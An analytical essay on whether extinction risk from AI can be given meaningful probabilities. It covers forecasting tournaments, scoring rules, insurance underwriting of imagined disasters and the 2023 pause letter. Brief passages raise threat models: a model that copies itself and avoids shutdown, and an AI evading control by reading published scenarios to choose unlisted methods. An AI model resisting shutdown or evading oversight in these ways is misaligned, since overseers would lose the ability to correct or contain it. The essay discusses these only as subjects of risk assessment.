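This argument does not imply that probabilities for one-off events are meaningless. Scott Alexander defends such probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with him. Alexander points out that someone can sensibly give a 50% chance of heads both for a fair coin and for a coin biased in an unknown direction. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and people can ask separately how much evidence supports it.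 Narayanan and Kapoor think almost no evidence supports the estimates of extinction risk from AI.

Better models wouldn't remove all the guesswork, because any model may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raise this problem for the low probabilities that scientists calculate for some disasters. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the calculation contains a serious mistake. If it does, thechance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from guesses about the mistake. This is a problem both for people who are sure that the risk from AI is tiny and for those who think it is large.

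### Can a good track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a good track record justifies trusting an extinction forecast that the forecaster can't explain, though people often trust other forecasts on this basis. Hardly anyone would believe a forecaster with a brilliant record on elections who announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, because skill at one subject may not carry over to another. Nobody can wait to see whether an extinction forecast comes true, so researchers have tried rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. If the forecasters all share a bias, this method will reward them for keeping it.

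Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the usual ways of scoring forecasters hardly penalize people who exaggerate small risks. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.04 if the event doesn't happen and 0.64 if it does. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher scores are better. The same forecast scores ln 0.8, or about −0.22, if the event doesn't happen and ln 0.2, or about −1.61, if it does.

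Suppose two forecasters, F and G, each forecast a different set of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. How many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G?

G's floor, *e*, is 0.01. The two forecasters differ only on the fraction *e* of events whose true probability is below the floor. On those events, F's average advantage is roughly *e* under the log score and *e*² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, it is roughly *e*² and *e*³, or one part in ten thousand and one in a million.

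Luck makes a much bigger difference. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so after N forecasts, luck alone will typically make the average scores differ by about √(0.1/N). F's advantage is detectable only when this difference is much smaller than *e*² or *e*³. That takes on the order of 1/*e*⁴ forecasts (a hundred million) for the log score and 1/*e*⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect from the record that a forecaster systematically overestimates such risks.

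The numbers are this large only if F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their forecasts are identical for everything above 1%, so luck on those events cancels out when their scores are compared. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, and only about 1,000 of them would have true probabilities below 1%. Those 1,000 probabilities average 0.5%, so about 5 of the events should happen, whereas G's forecasts imply 10.

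Bigger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 unrelated events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one. An average score across all the forecaster's predictions could easily hide the exaggeration, but anyone who looked at the unlikely events separately would see it.

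The scoring argument therefore adds less than it seems to. People can test whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general, but they can't find 300 events that resemble extinction from AI. A forecaster who is accurate about rare floods and bank failures might still be wrong about AI by a factor of 1,000. This is the reference class problem again, which is a strong enough objection without the argument about a trillion forecasts.

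### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to a government restricting people on the basis of an extinction probability it couldn't explain, even if the probability were correct. A government owes people an explanation because they can't ignore its laws, as they could ignore someone's odds on the Kentucky Derby. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore think a law must not rest on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, an idea close to what the philosopher John Rawls called public reason. This requirement matters most when a policy is expensive and the costs fall mainly on a few people.

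Narayanan and Kapoor repeat the argument in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They contrast requiring licenses to build AI, which restricts freedom, with spending more public money on defenses against it, which does not. They also doubt that anyone could quantify the harm of violating the principle. If they are right, a restriction could be unjustified even when its expected benefits exceed its measurable costs.

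But reasonable people can also reject the belief that advanced AI is safe. Developers who go ahead may be exposing everyone to a catastrophe, and most people never agreed to that risk. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why private companies should have such power over the human future. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a state has to justify itself because it coerces people, while a company that sells software doesn't coerce anyone. But liberal states do coerce people who endanger others, such as drunk drivers, and can cite accident statistics to justify it. The requirement that states justify coercion therefore can't settle whether to restrict AI developers without a view of what counts as adequate evidence.

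The evidence also need not be a probability. When governments closed schools in March 2020, they could explain how infections multiply and how few hospital beds they had, even though estimates of the eventual death toll varied widely. Reasonable people could follow that explanation and check parts of it. A government that wanted to restrict AI might likewise cite what models had done in tests. Reasonable people might not find the tests persuasive, but they could judge them without relying on an estimate of the probability of extinction.

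### Biased estimates and the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and their colleagues then reinforce the belief. Someone who thinks the technology is that powerful can reasonably think it might do enormous harm. In the AI safety community, they say, having a high "p(doom)", or personal estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, has become a way to show commitment. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about existential risk. Unlike a bias among election forecasters, which would become clear after a few elections, this bias may never be detected.

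titotal describes another way to guess too high, called "humility bias". A friend who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked how likely a giant eruption at Yellowstone is in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his modesty has made him wrong by a factor of 700.

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about incentives is much weaker. Under the log score, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of the plausible range. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the best strategy is to report the mean. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. The mean is about 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest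 that the median, 0.01%, may be closer to what people intuitively mean by a "true belief". However, the forecaster should think the catastrophe is about 1% likely overall, and that is the right figure for weighing costs and benefits.

Biases can also make estimates of the risk too low. People tend to expect the future to resemble the present, and some avoid information that would frighten them. titotal also notes that in 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 50% chance at each, but a candidate who survives one stage is probably more likely to survive the next. Skeptics who divide an AI catastrophe into many steps and multiply the probabilities can make the same mistake.

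Narayanan and Kapoor set aside the reasons that estimates of extinction risk might be too low, partly because they find those reasons less persuasive but mainly because they think the burden of proof is asymmetric. Advocates of policies that restrict freedom use high estimates to justify them, so they have to defend those estimates, including against the charge that they are inflated. If people someday used low estimates to argue for restrictions, those estimates would deserve the same scrutiny.

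This is a reasonable rule for debating whether the state may coerce someone, but it doesn't help estimate the size of the risk, which requires considering errors in both directions. Low estimates can also do great harm even when no one proposes a restriction. If officials leave a dangerous project alone because they have heard that the risk is one in a million, they are relying on a number no better founded than Hubinger's.

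### Pascal's wager

Narayanan and Kapoor see the reasoning of Pascal's wager in some arguments about AI. Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is rational even if God's existence is very unlikely, because an unbeliever stands to lose an eternity of happiness. Similarly, if extinction is unimaginably bad because it prevents all future lives, any chance of it, however small, makes preventing it everyone's top priority forever.

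Narayanan and Kapoor are right to reject calculations that treat extinction as an infinite loss. If the loss is infinite, every policy with any chance of causing extinction has an infinite expected loss. That includes restrictions on AI, since they might also backfire. A government therefore can't use the calculation to choose between these policies.

Narayanan and Kapoor extend the worry to finite losses. With billions of lives at stake, they say, even a 1% risk would call for much more spending and perhaps for drastic steps such as stopping AI development, so it is vital to recognize that the estimates have no method behind them. They are right about the arithmetic, since 1% of eight billion lives is 80 million. But the objection to Pascal's wager applies to tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous stakes, and 1% is not tiny in that sense. Most people would reasonably refuse to board a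 plane with a 1% chance of crashing. The objection therefore doesn't apply to someone who has good reason to think the risk is 1%, and the rest of the essay examines whether anyone does.

### Hickman's defense of numbers

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied the following month in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024). She argues that everyone makes claims about the future, and that people who avoid numbers make theirs less clearly. Readers understand words such as "negligible", which Narayanan and Kapoor use, in very different ways.

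Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They take this to show that people can't interpret such numbers. But without the number, nobody would have known how oddly she was using "optimist". They add that 15% is about a thousand times higher than the level at which they would use the word, which puts their own threshold near 0.015%.

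Hickman also thinks probabilities are useful because people can revise them. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Forecasters put the chance at 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and about 70% on February 11, while newspapers and magazines ran confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on February 24. The example shows that forecasts can be useful even when an event is hard to classify. But these forecasters could watch troops gather at the border and learned the answer within weeks, while people who forecast extinction from AI have no comparable signs to watch and no answer coming that soon.

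In another of Hickman's examples, one person puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given such an attack a 1% chance and raises their estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance and raises theirs only to 10.2%. She argues that the size of each revision shows what each person had expected.

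Her figures for the first person are inconsistent. She calls the change tenfold when it is a thousandfold, and an event with a prior probability of 1% can justify at most a hundredfold increase. If the catastrophe had a one-in-a-million chance overall and could happen only after such an attack, its chance given the attack would be one in a million divided by 1%, or 1 in 10,000. The mistake somewhat helps her case, because nobody could have spotted it if she had written "very unlikely" and "somewhat less unlikely". But checking only shows whether a person's numbers are consistent, and the corrected figures could still be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

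Hickman's best argument concerns how governments divide money and attention among asteroids, climate change and AI. A solid estimate of a tiny risk may matter less to that decision than a large body of speculation about a bigger one. Cosmos Institute replies that governments already prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability of the next one. They fund several approaches at once and look for cheap, reversible measures. That is sensible, but governments still have to decide how much to spend on each danger, and Hickman would say that this decision depends on some view of the odds, even if nobody writes it down.

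Hickman takes no position on whether governments should restrict AI. She thinks these forecasts are useful to policymakers mainly for identifying the events that would precede a catastrophe, and she cares less about the final percentages. Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to forecast measurable milestones in AI, so they and Hickman disagree less in practice than the tone of her reply suggests.

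A further problem with using the percentages is that, as Hickman says, they depend partly on whether governments intervene. Suppose astronomers found an asteroid on a collision course and were certain that governments would deflect it. The probability of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. Similarly, a forecaster may give a low p(doom) because she expects strict regulation. A government considering a restriction needs to know how much the restriction would change the risk, which it can't work out from a single probability of catastrophe, however accurate.

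### Does the essay show that precaution is unjustified?

Narayanan and Kapoor reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary. They also say that restrictions would probably increase existential risk, a claim they promise to defend later. In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander asks how anyone can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that they would make things worse, if nobody can estimate the risk. Englander adds that it isn't clear that governments should restrict AI either.

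This objection is serious because a forecast of how restrictions would affect the chance of extinction, like a forecast of extinction itself, has no reference class and no reliable theory behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they write that the consequences of each policy, including doing nothing, are uncertain even in direction, and that limiting who can obtain powerful AI "might help to contain a superintelligence". If so, whether the limits are unnecessary depends partly on how likely a superintelligence is.

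Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do good on balance even if the risk is negligible. Englander also asks whether such policies shouldn't do good if the risk is high. Lifeboats would fail Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because on a ship with a negligible chance of sinking they only take up space. Any expensive measure whose sole benefit is to prevent a catastrophe will also fail, however likely the catastrophe is. A government that applies the test to every restriction will therefore make the same choices as one that believes the risk is negligible, although Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody knows that it is.

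They can defend the test as a rule about the burden of proof, but that defense rests mostly on the legitimacy premise. The unreliability of the forecasts doesn't show by itself that restrictions are wrong. The essay does show that a government should not say "experts put the risk at 10%, so we are banning this" and expect people to accept it. This matters because many people argue in roughly this way. An advocate of precaution doesn't need the 10% figure if they argue instead that the danger is credible and irreversible, and that the restriction would reduce it. But they have to support each of those claims, and ignorance of the odds doesn't support any of them.

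Narayanan and Kapoor describe their objection to the forecasts as empirical and say that things could in theory change, "though we aren't holding our breath". For example, researchers could learn enough from small failures of control, and from a theory of how training shapes what AI systems pursue, to estimate the risk from AI as astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids, but that still seems far off.

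Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a credible forecast of human-level AI would change their priorities. In 2024 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but dismissed the question, because it defined intelligence by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They write that if they had believed the forecast in its full sense, they would have supported making a safe transition to human-level AI a global priority. Such a priority need not include restrictions, but they would evidently set it because of what AI could do, without waiting for a well-founded probability of extinction. AI agents that finish a day's skilled programming are much better evidence of ability than exam results were.

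## Two ways of getting numbers: a forecasting tournament and insurance underwriting

The wide spread of estimates in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. The tournament tried to get probabilities of human extinction by paying people to argue about them. In December 2025, Carpenter and colleagues proposed another method, having insurance underwriters put figures on disasters that have never happened.

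### The tournament of 2022

The institute recruited 80 experts, including AI specialists, and 89 "superforecasters", people who have proved unusually accurate at predicting political and economic events, mostly no more than two years ahead. The term comes from research by Philip Tetlock, one of the organizers.

Participants worked in teams over four stages, revising their forecasts and writing down their reasons. The organizers offered money for accuracy and for persuading others. They could check short-range forecasts against events, but they could not reward a correct forecast of extinction after it happened. For forecasts about years after 2030, they therefore rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring.

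In the tournament, extinction meant a world population below 5,000, and a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median estimates of the risk from AI:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
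| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The AI experts disagreed with one another even more than they disagreed with the superforecasters. The two groups' median probabilities of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of eight. Among the AI experts, a quarter gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more, a 48-fold difference. Only a quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more. A government that relied on the AI experts would still have to choose among widely differing estimates.

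Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because their forecasts were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. Confirmation bias is a plausible explanation, but a more charitable one is that the arguments about 2100 contained little real evidence, so even a perfectly rational participant would have had little reason to change their mind.

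Hadshar reports that the participants who were best at predicting other people's answers also gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, had a median of 0.24%. This pattern deserves little weight, because superforecasters scored higher than experts by better predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. They were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Narayanan and Kapoor add in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that any later tournament would have a further problem, because participants could guess what others will say by looking up the 2022 medians, which are now public.

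When the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among threats to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, presumably because they thought work on AI risk was short of money. So people can disagree about the risk by a factor of eight and still agree on where the next research grant should go, though the organizers didn't ask either group about bans.

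### Why the two camps stayed apart

Some readers of the results, including Scott Alexander, suspected that the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for worrying about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the study, recommended many of the concerned group. The organizers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between the groups isn't evidence of how much experts in general disagree.

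The study lasted eight weeks. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarize that person's view. They became good at this, but it hardly changed their minds. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. "Existential catastrophe" included both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years.

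The discussions caused little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said it was because governments and the public were starting to take the risk seriously. As Hickman warned, such estimates depend partly on what governments do.

Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's forecast for 2100. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of a reassuring discovery by 2030. The discovery would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and its absence would raise it to 29.7%. This would be a good crux by the study's standards. The two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25%, because otherwise she should already have changed her estimate.

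Participants and organizers came up with about 250 candidate questions. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find a model that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Theoretical arguments did not persuade the skeptics, but they said a demonstration like this would shift their views. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. A dramatic finding could have a bigger effect, because the average also includes the more likely, undramatic outcomes. Even so, the two camps will probably still disagree in 2030.

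The two groups disagreed mainly about what happens once AI is powerful, and how quickly. Skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. Skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low human well-being. Skeptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived. This is the same disagreement over reference classes that Alexander had with Cowen, and the two groups had not resolved it after 80 hours of work.

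The skeptics were also more worried than their median suggests. They gave a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the concerned group gave 32%. One skeptic thought policy should be the same whether the chance was 1% or 25%, since both were far too high. That is right for precautions worth taking at a 1% chance, but wrong for those worth taking only at 10% or more, which may well include the most expensive ones.

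### What the forecasters got wrong about AI

By September 2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The paper also covers three standard tests of language models, in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Across the four results, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

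The superforecasters' mistake about AI's performance on a mathematics test doesn't show that they were also wrong about extinction. To get a rough idea of how much the mistake matters, we can use a question the organizers asked after the tournament. They told participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or an equally profound transformation, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. Certainty that AGI was coming would therefore roughly quadruple the superforecasters' estimate, but the experts' would still be about six times as high, compared with nine times before. Most of the disagreement is about whether such an AI would kill everyone.

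This calculation may understate the problem. AI that arrives in 2030 leaves less time for safety research than AI that arrives in 2069, and more years before 2100 in which something could go wrong. If the superforecasters were wrong about AI progress because they generally expect slow change, the same habit may have lowered their estimate of what AGI would do. These are reasons to trust the 0.38% estimate less, but they don't show that 3% is right.

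Across all the settled questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Experts also expected faster progress in green technology than superforecasters did, and their forecasts there were further off. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. A general expectation of fast technological progress would lead to better forecasts about AI and worse ones about hydrogen.

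The organizers had hoped to use participants' accuracy on short-range questions to decide whose long-range forecasts to trust. They found no correlation between a participant's accuracy so far and their estimate of any existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would have expected this result, because they think nobody can measure skill at forecasting such rare events.

The institute has since set up a larger panel that answers new questions about once a month. In the panel's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million reward.

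Superforecasters have moved toward the experts on how much AI will matter, and the two groups' forecasts are now nearly identical. The panel uses a scale on which electricity is an 8, agriculture a 9 and the rise of humans a 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), superforecasters' average forecast of the level AI will reach by 2040 rose from 7.50 in the summer of 2025 to 7.89 in the spring of 2026, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

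Superforecasters now give higher estimates than experts for smaller disasters, reversing the earlier order. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, while the median expert gave 62%. But an event that kills 50 people is very far from extinction, and titotal's figures on terrorism show how unreliable it is to extrapolate from one to the other.

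### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Most forecasting questions describe an outcome in a sentence or two and leave forecasters to imagine how it might come about. Carpenter and colleagues think people would estimate better with a detailed story in front of them, and that someone should write those stories systematically. They call this "dark speculation".

Their model is American terrorism insurance. Insurers have few large attacks to learn from, so a federal program sends them hypothetical ones. In one, a car bomb goes off at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and the wind carries radioactive cesium about 10 kilometers to the northeast. Each insurer must estimate what it would lose in property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical costs. It can do so fairly well because it knows which buildings and employers it covers in that part of the city.

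Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, in a repeating cycle. An agency, which could be a government body, a charity or an insurance firm, writes a detailed account of a catastrophe, including who does what and the points at which someone could have stopped it. Underwriters, who assess risks for insurers, then estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency adds their figures to the estimates for disasters that have already happened, publishes the result and writes another account. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in someone else's laboratory and leaves it in New York subway cars that 5,000 people ride before the system shuts down.

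A story like this can be useful even if nobody agrees on its probability. It shows where someone could step in, for instance by watching for suspicious requests to AI systems or checking the laboratories that stock the ingredients.

The underlying mathematics is standard in insurance. Let N(t) be the number of catastrophes up to time t, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the loss from each. The total loss is

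X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Zₙ, where n = N(t).

In the simplest version, catastrophes arrive at random at a steady average rate, and the size of one has no bearing on the size or timing of the next. The expected annual loss is the rate multiplied by the average loss. A disaster that happens once in 20 years on average and costs $40 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion a year. The chance that it won't happen in a given decade is 61%, so an insurer who looked only at the last ten years would probably put the loss at zero.

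Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that "God alone knows". The total risk is the sum of all three. An event moves from the third group to the second when someone first tells a story about it, and into the first if it happens. An analyst who doesn't speculate counts the observed disasters and notices only some of the imaginable ones. If the imaginable ones have an expected loss of $2 billion a year and the analyst would have noticed a quarter of them anyway, the estimate leaves out $1.5 billion a year of that loss.

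That result, however, depends on the generous assumption that mistakes in the underwriters' loss figures average out to zero. The paper measures the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimates rather than the true risk. If underwriters consistently exaggerate the danger of AI, the analyst who ignores the stories may be closer to the truth.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the scheme. Underwriters can estimate how often an observed disaster happens by dividing the number of past cases by the number of years. An imagined disaster has no past cases, so they have to use their judgment, like the forecasters in the tournament. Insurers in the terrorism program mainly estimate losses and don't have to estimate how likely the Atlanta bomb is, which is harder. The program is therefore a good precedent for estimating losses, but the argument over AI is mostly about probabilities.

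### Why the writers and the underwriters must be separate

People who have written a vivid story about the end of the world are not the best judges of how likely it is. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, because more things have to happen for it to come true. Carpenter and colleagues therefore want underwriters who did not help write the stories and can say when one is far-fetched. They worry about "red line" events, whose expected loss is so large that a regulator would delay or prohibit AI. Without skeptical underwriters, one frightening story whose risk is badly overestimated could lead to a ban.

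Separation can only help if the underwriters know something about the risk. The paper assumes that the bigger and more exaggerated the calamity, the better they will be at correcting its probability, but offers no evidence. Most of underwriters' experience is with losses that leave an insurer able to pay claims. They might be skeptical of a story about extinction simply because they have never seen anything like it, which was also true of many real disasters before they happened.

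The paper also treats each round of story-writing as independent. A team that writes ten stories about biological weapons gets quicker but tends to repeat itself, whereas a new team may think of something different. The organizers could bring in new teams, but that wouldn't make the catastrophes themselves independent. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real attacks may cluster after someone discovers a new weakness, and that a failed power grid can bring down the financial system. If several disasters are likely to strike together, the expected loss may look tolerable even though a ruinous year is much more likely than the simple model implies.

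Adding up the stories is difficult. The chance of a nerve agent attack on exactly twenty New York subway cars on a particular February morning is practically zero, so underwriters must be pricing a whole class of similar attacks. If another story has the attack in Chicago, they may count much of the same risk twice. The paper says that the classes must not overlap but doesn't explain how to draw the boundaries. Alexander's starship raised the same difficulty, since the answer depended on how finely one divided the list.

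### What stays off the list

The tournament recorded what its participants believed and what evidence they said would change their minds, but it didn't turn uncertainty about AI into risk in Knight's sense. The participants knew which outcome they were estimating, but neither group could give grounds for its figure that the other would accept. The tournament also didn't produce an agreed range, because a quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more while many superforecasters said practically zero.

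Underwriting addresses radical uncertainty in the strict sense better than a forecasting tournament does, because it adds events to the list of possible outcomes. Most of these events then become cases of Knightian uncertainty. Some may become ordinary risks if underwriters also have relevant data, as they might for a cyberattack on a hospital chain. Extinction is the least likely to become one.

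However many stories the agency collects, some events will remain unimagined, and the model can't estimate their cost. The list is obviously incomplete if every round still produces something new, but when new ideas stop coming, either the list is nearly complete or the writers may have run out of imagination. Carpenter and colleagues warn that analysts who have speculated a lot may become overconfident about what is left. They add that an AI system trying to evade control, unlike a hurricane, could read the published stories and choose a method that wasn't in them. The agency could keep some stories secret, but then fewer people could check or improve them.

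An incomplete list of disasters can still be useful to a government. If the underwriters' figures are about right, the total for the imagined and observed disasters is a minimum, since any missing disasters can only add to the losses. Suppose that minimum is $10 billion a year and a licensing scheme would prevent half of it. The scheme would then be worth at least $5 billion a year, and a government could adopt it at a cost of $3 billion without knowing anything about the unimagined disasters. If the scheme costs $8 billion, the government can't tell from the list whether it is worthwhile, because the missing disasters might or might not make up the difference. Any estimate of the costs is also incomplete, since nobody can list all the discoveries that a restriction would delay. Carpenter and colleagues leave the benefits of AI out of their model, so a government that used only their list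 would count unknown harms more carefully than unknown benefits.

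## The 2023 pause letter judged by rules for deciding without probabilities

The forecasting tournament produced no probability of extinction that both camps would accept. A government that has to act anyway can use rules that decision theorists designed for choosing without probabilities. The open letter of March 2023 is a good test case for these rules because it called for an expensive precaution without estimating the risk.

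### The letter and what came of it

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on existential risk, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange this quickly.

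The labs and outside experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which independent experts would then audit. The protocols had to ensure that systems following them were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research. It set a burden of proof instead of giving a probability. Under that standard, nobody should develop powerful AI without well-justified confidence that its effects will be good and its risks manageable.

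The institute had counted 27,565 signatures by May 5, and *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) put the total above 30,000 in September. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.

Few of the early signatories seem to have expected a pause. For *Why They're Worried*, written for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 of them, heard back from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. They signed because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". The sample is small and self-selected, but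 the answers are a reason to judge the proposal on its merits rather than by the number of famous people who endorsed it.

Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who signed the letter, argued from irreversibility. Developers normally release software, see what goes wrong and revise it, but he said that with today's AI, people may someday get only one chance.

Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) reported that no pause had followed six months after the letter and that work on advanced AI was still moving ahead rapidly, although the letter had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI. *The right way to regulate AI* (2024), an economist's commentary in the Oman Observer, describes the signatories as following the precautionary principle, which calls for slowing down and learning more when an activity could do irreparable harm. The economist objects that a pause delays benefits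 such as better cancer detection, and wants fears about AI to rest on more than speculation.

### One table, several rules

According to John Maynard Keynes, people who have no basis for a probability assume that the future will resemble the present, trust market prices or go along with majority opinion. Sunstein (2024) recounts in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that Keynes thought all of these habits "liable to collapse". The same habits appear in the debate about AI. Cowen relies on the record of past technology and on market prices, and anyone who quotes a median forecast of extinction relies on the opinion of a group.

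The formal rules start from a table of the outcome of each option in each possible situation. Suppose a government must decide whether the labs continue or pause, and AI is either safe or dangerous. If the labs continue, safe AI is worth 100 and dangerous AI causes a catastrophe worth −1,000. If they pause, the world gets neither. The numbers are invented to illustrate how each rule works.

| Option | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
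|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the government had a probability *p* that AI is dangerous, it could compare expected values. Continuing is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, which is zero when *p* = 100/1,100, or about 9%. The labs should therefore continue at the 3% that the tournament's median AI expert gave for extinction by 2100, but pause at the 20% that the concerned group ended up with in the later study.

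The maxmin rule, often spelled "maximin", needs no probabilities. The government picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 if the labs continue and 0 if they pause, so under this rule they should pause.

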